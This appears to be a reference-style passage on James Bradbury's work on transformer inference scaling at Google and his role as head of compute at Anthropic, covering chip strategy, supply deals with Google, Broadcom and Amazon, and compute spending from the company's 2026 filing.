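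Pope and colleagues also divided the work among the chips differently depending on the task. In decoding, each chip keeps its own piece of the parameters, and the chips exchange the much smaller intermediate results. In prefill with large batches, the intermediate results are larger than the parameters, so moving the parameters requires less communication. When each table of parameters is split along both its rows and its columns, communication time falls with the square root of the number of chips, so four times as many chips halve it. With a split in only one direction, it stays about the same.

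Long texts also take up a lot of memory, because a transformer stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. In a model of PaLM's size with ordinary attention, the keys and values for 512 texts of 2,048 tokens would fill 3 terabytes, three times as much as the parameters. PaLM used an existing technique, multiquery attention, in which many parts of the attention mechanism share one set of keys and values. This saves memory, but not if every chip stores a copy of the set, so the team gave each chip the keys and values for different texts. With 512 texts at once, the longest text that would fit was then 10,700 tokens, compared with 330 with ordinary attention.

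"Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference" compares its system with published results for FasterTransformer, which ran on 16 to 32 Nvidia A100 GPUs. Because the chips differ, the comparison uses MFU rather than raw speed. On Megatron, a model with 530 billion parameters, the paper's system had the higher MFU at all but one of the response times tested. MFU is a fair way to compare how well software uses its chips, but it leaves out chip prices, so it can't show which system was cheaper to run.

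MFU also affects how long a training run takes. Training needs about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, because the backward pass through the network takes roughly twice as much as the forward pass. The total number of operations is about 6 × parameters × tokens. A hypothetical model of PaLM's size trained on one trillion tokens would need about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. On 4,096 fourth-generation TPUs, that would take 67 days (6.5 million chip-hours) at an MFU of 50%, or 83 days (8.2 million chip-hours) at 40%.

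## Head of compute at Anthropic: company statements and press reports

The evidence for Bradbury's work at Anthropic comes from his employer, its suppliers and the press rather than papers and code. It establishes his title and the name of one person who reports to him, but shows very little about which decisions he makes.

### The title and the posts around it

Google's November 2025 announcement of its Ironwood chip gave Bradbury's title as head of compute. Two Chinese news stories from August 2026, 东方财富网's *Anthropic挖来谷歌TPU功勋老将 定制化芯片浪潮愈演愈烈* and 凤凰网's *谷歌TPU之父，被Anthropic连夜挖走了*, gave the same title. Both covered the same news, so they are hardly independent, but they show that he still held the post nine months later.

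According to the job advertisement for an engineer on Anthropic's compute team, the team plans capacity, advises on the budget, and provides finance and engineering leaders with expertise on performance, meaning how fast and cheaply software runs on the chips. The performance work is close to what Bradbury did at Google. The advertisement doesn't describe the duties of the team's head, so it gives only some idea of what his post involves.

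Several other people at Anthropic have titles similar to his. Tom Brown, a co-founder of the company, is chief compute officer, according to Constantin (2026), in *Monzo founder Tom Blomfield joins Anthropic*. Blomfield, who co-founded the digital bank Monzo, announced in July 2026 that he would work on the compute team alongside Brown. Rahul Patil joined Anthropic as chief technology officer in October 2025 from the payments company Stripe. Eric Boyd announced on LinkedIn in April 2026 that he was joining as head of infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Poaches Microsoft Executive to Lead Infrastructure* (2026). He had been Microsoft's president of AI platform, according to Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*.

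The titles suggest that Bradbury reports to Brown, but no public source confirms this, and he could equally report to Patil. The division between Boyd's responsibility for infrastructure and Bradbury's for compute is also unclear, since both words can cover data centres and the software that runs in them.

### Amir Salek and the chip effort

On Friday 21 August 2026 Anthropic said that Amir Salek was joining the compute team. He would report to Bradbury, according to the Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle, and this is the only public reporting line involving Bradbury. Salek founded Google's custom chip business in 2013, after eight years at Nvidia. At Anthropic he is to build and lead a team that designs AI chips, according to 鲍 in *Anthropic自研芯片落子*.

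This is the best evidence of how far Bradbury's responsibilities extend. His papers are about using accelerators, not designing them, so Salek probably has experience that his new manager lacks. The two men overlapped at Google, but none of the reports of the hire indicates whether they worked together.

Clive Chan, the second hardware employee on OpenAI's chip team, had moved to Anthropic in June, before Salek arrived, and Anthropic set up a custom silicon unit in August, 凤凰网 reported. Chan had worked on Jalapeno, a chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom and planned to start using before the end of 2026. Anthropic also intends to design hardware with Samsung, according to 鲍, and has placed a first order of about $250 million with Fractile, a British chip start-up.

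A company that designs its own chips can fit them to its models and is less exposed to other firms' shortages, but these benefits take years to arrive. The Deccan Chronicle credits Salek with the first seven generations of TPU. The seventh, Ironwood, went on general sale in late 2025, three years after he left Google. On that schedule, a chip that Anthropic began designing in August 2026 would not be ready before about 2029, though experienced partners could shorten the wait. Until then, the compute team has to rely on other companies' chips.

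### Three kinds of chip, then four

In its October 2025 announcement, Anthropic described a strategy built on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. It now also trains and runs Claude on AMD's GPUs. Brown explained the approach in a November 2026 video for investors, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison transcribed.

Anthropic uses several kinds of chip partly because different jobs depend on different parts of a chip. As in the PaLM experiments, reading a prompt depends mostly on arithmetic speed, while writing an answer depends mostly on memory speed. Having several kinds lets the company run each job on the chip that does it most cheaply. Anthropic gives this reason in general terms but has published little about which jobs run on which chips.

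Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, gave an example of a related practice, moving the same chips between jobs. Anthropic was then using a million Trainium2 chips in Project Rainier, an Amazon cluster spread over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Most of them did inference. In the evening, when fewer people were using Claude, some switched to training, and those training runs paused the next day as demand rose. This switching keeps chips that Anthropic needs for the afternoon peak from sitting idle at night.

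An Amazon engineer told Albergotti that Rainier could reach 1,300 exaflops, or 1.3 × 10²¹ operations per second. At that speed and an MFU of 40%, the hypothetical trillion-token training run would take under two hours, compared with 83 days on 4,096 TPUs. The true gap is probably smaller, because peak figures for newer chips often assume less precise arithmetic, and nobody would give the whole cluster to one such job. The comparison still shows how much the scale of Bradbury's field has changed since he worked on PaLM.

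The other reason for using several platforms is to avoid dependence on one supplier. If Nvidia's deliveries are late, work can move to TPUs. A buyer with alternatives can also bargain harder. This works only if the same model runs well on each kind of chip. In a 2026 interview, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, stressed this interchangeability and the custom compilers and other software that make it possible, according to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, a transcript with a summary.

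This strategy requires more software work. Engineers have to write kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as multiplying tables of numbers, separately for each type of chip. They also have to divide models differently, because the chips differ in memory and in their links to neighbouring chips. The strategy also leads to more errors. Willison recalled that in 2025 Anthropic reported faults in Claude that affected only its TPU deployments.

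Brown acknowledged that many people had thought the effort was not worth it. Whether it is depends on the size of the company. If a new platform takes 40 engineers half a year, at $1 million per engineer per year, it costs $20 million, a serious expense for a start-up. A company spending $10 billion a quarter on compute would recover that in about three weeks by saving 1%, although upkeep would continue as long as it used the chip.

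AI has also reduced the work of adding a platform. According to Brown, supporting a new chip used to take dozens of engineers months. For AMD, Anthropic gave the task to its model Mythos, which had Claude running in three days and ported or wrote almost all the kernels. If later chips go as smoothly, the strongest argument against using many platforms will be much weaker.

Brown also told investors about "compute multipliers", improvements that get the same result from fewer chips. With a multiplier of 4, a training run that once needed 100 units of compute needs 25. Multipliers multiply together, so raising MFU from 40% to 50%, a multiplier of 1.25, would turn that 4 into 5. Bradbury's research at Google aimed at gains of this kind, but in these remarks Brown did not link him to any of Anthropic's gains.

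### The agreements with Google, Broadcom and Amazon

Anthropic announced three especially large supply agreements in the seven months from October 2025 to April 2026:

| Announced | Partner | Chips | Capacity | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Google | Up to 1 million TPUs | Well over 1 GW | During 2026 |
| 6 April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | Next-generation TPUs | Multiple GW | From 2027 |
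| April 2026 | Amazon | Trainium2 to Trainium4 | Up to 5 GW | Nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 |

A gigawatt (GW) measures how much power the equipment can draw, not how much computing it does. If a million chips share one gigawatt, each gets a kilowatt, including its share of the power for the surrounding equipment. Newer chips do more computing per kilowatt, so a gigawatt in 2027 should train larger models than a gigawatt in 2025. Companies quote power partly because it is hard to get, and a data centre is of no use without a grid connection.

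Anthropic valued the first agreement at tens of billions of dollars. When Anthropic (2026) announced the second, Rao called it the company's largest compute commitment so far. The announcement includes neither a price nor an exact capacity, but 鲍 put the capacity at about 3.5 GW. According to Google Cloud (2026), some of it will come as a cloud service and some as Google-designed chips that Broadcom supplies. Both channels depend on the same TPU design.

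Later the same month, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud technologies, with an option on chips that Amazon has yet to develop. According to Amazon, the commitment also covers tens of millions of cores of Graviton, its general-purpose processor. In return, Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and may add up to $20 billion, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested. If Amazon invests the full amount, its total investment will be about a third of what Anthropic has committed to spend.

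Using several kinds of chip protects Anthropic against a failure at any one supplier, but two of its suppliers also finance it, which complicates the claim of independence. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets and that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%.

The announcements don't credit Bradbury with any of this. The executives they quote are Rao and chief executive Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud, and Andy Jassy of Amazon. A head of compute would normally advise on which chips to order and how many, so Bradbury very likely had a part in the decisions, though how large a part is unknown.

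### What Anthropic spends on compute

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document that American law requires for a public sale of shares, was dated 26 October 2026 and provided far better figures. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, about 55% of its $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

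In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) reported an estimate that most of the money went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. By that estimate, research took more than $4.5 billion and serving customers less than $3 billion. This is consistent with Albergotti's report that most of the Trainium2 chips did inference, because he was describing one cluster several months earlier, and researchers also run inference, for example when a model learns by trying out answers to problems.

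According to Willison's summary of a Financial Times report, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter and earned $1.70 for each dollar it spent on computing power. That works out to about $9.9 billion spent on compute in three months, which is more than in the previous six if the newspaper and the filing count the same costs.

Future obligations are much larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and predicted that the company would need still more. At the third quarter's rate of spending, $800 billion would last 20 years, so Anthropic is counting on spending much more and on revenue growing to match. If demand grew more slowly, it would owe money for chips it could not fully use, but if it ordered too few, it would have to turn customers away. Capacity planners like Bradbury's team have to choose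 between these risks years ahead.

Anthropic has also put off paying some of the cost. According to Rijo, $42 billion of notes cover rent for chips under the Broadcom arrangement. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, a rate that doubles a debt in about eight years. Even so, Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, a case study of Anthropic for the research group Epoch AI, concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to hold back the growth of compute in the near term. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in hand.

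### Bradbury's public statements

Bradbury's best-known statement as head of compute is his three-sentence comment in the Ironwood announcement. He said that demand for Claude was growing exponentially and that Anthropic was adding compute while advancing its research and products. He also said that Ironwood, which improved inference and made training easier to scale, would help the company grow efficiently and stay fast and reliable.

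This customer endorsement is weak evidence about the chip because Bradbury gave no measurements and did not compare it with Trainium or Nvidia's chips, which his team also uses. The claim that Ironwood performs more than four times as well per chip as its predecessor comes from Vahdat and Lohmeyer, who work for Google.

The wording of Bradbury's comment may not reveal much about his own thinking either. It begins, "Our customers, from Fortune 500 companies to startups, depend on Claude". Rao had used almost the same sentence two weeks earlier in Anthropic's announcement of the Google agreement, which also contains the phrase about pushing the boundaries of research and product development. Most likely, Bradbury or a press officer writing for him worked from the company's standard text. He put his name to the comment, so it is still fair to call it his public position.

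His two reasons for adding compute, customers and research, fit the spending figures, although he mentioned customers first and most of the money went to research. The hope of staying reliable proved harder to fulfil. In April 2026 Anthropic admitted that rapid consumer growth had affected Claude's reliability and performance, especially at peak hours. It attributed the problems to strain on its infrastructure, not to any fault in the TPUs.

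Bradbury's other known statement as head of compute is a comment in Google's November 2024 announcement of larger computing clusters. He said the clusters gave Anthropic the scale it needed to speed up its work on AI. This comment has the same limits as his other statement.

At the Google Cloud Next conference in Las Vegas in April 2026, a 45-minute technical session covered how Anthropic scales Claude on TPUs. Bradbury would have been a natural choice of speaker, but there is no evidence that he spoke. An early listing, Google Cloud's *Scaling Claude*, advertised a discussion of the engineering and economic decisions behind the next generation of Claude. The later one, Google Cloud's *Architecting for Frontier AI Labs*, put more emphasis on reliability. Neither names a speaker, and Anthropic (2026) left the session out of its own agenda for the event.

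Bradbury appears to have made no public statement on alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), the risks of AI or how governments should regulate it. Anthropic has said a good deal about these subjects, some of it about compute. In October 2025 it said that the additional TPUs would support alignment research as well as customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies disclose how they allocate their compute, and gives the company's own figures. Bradbury's job does not show that he agrees with the company's positions.
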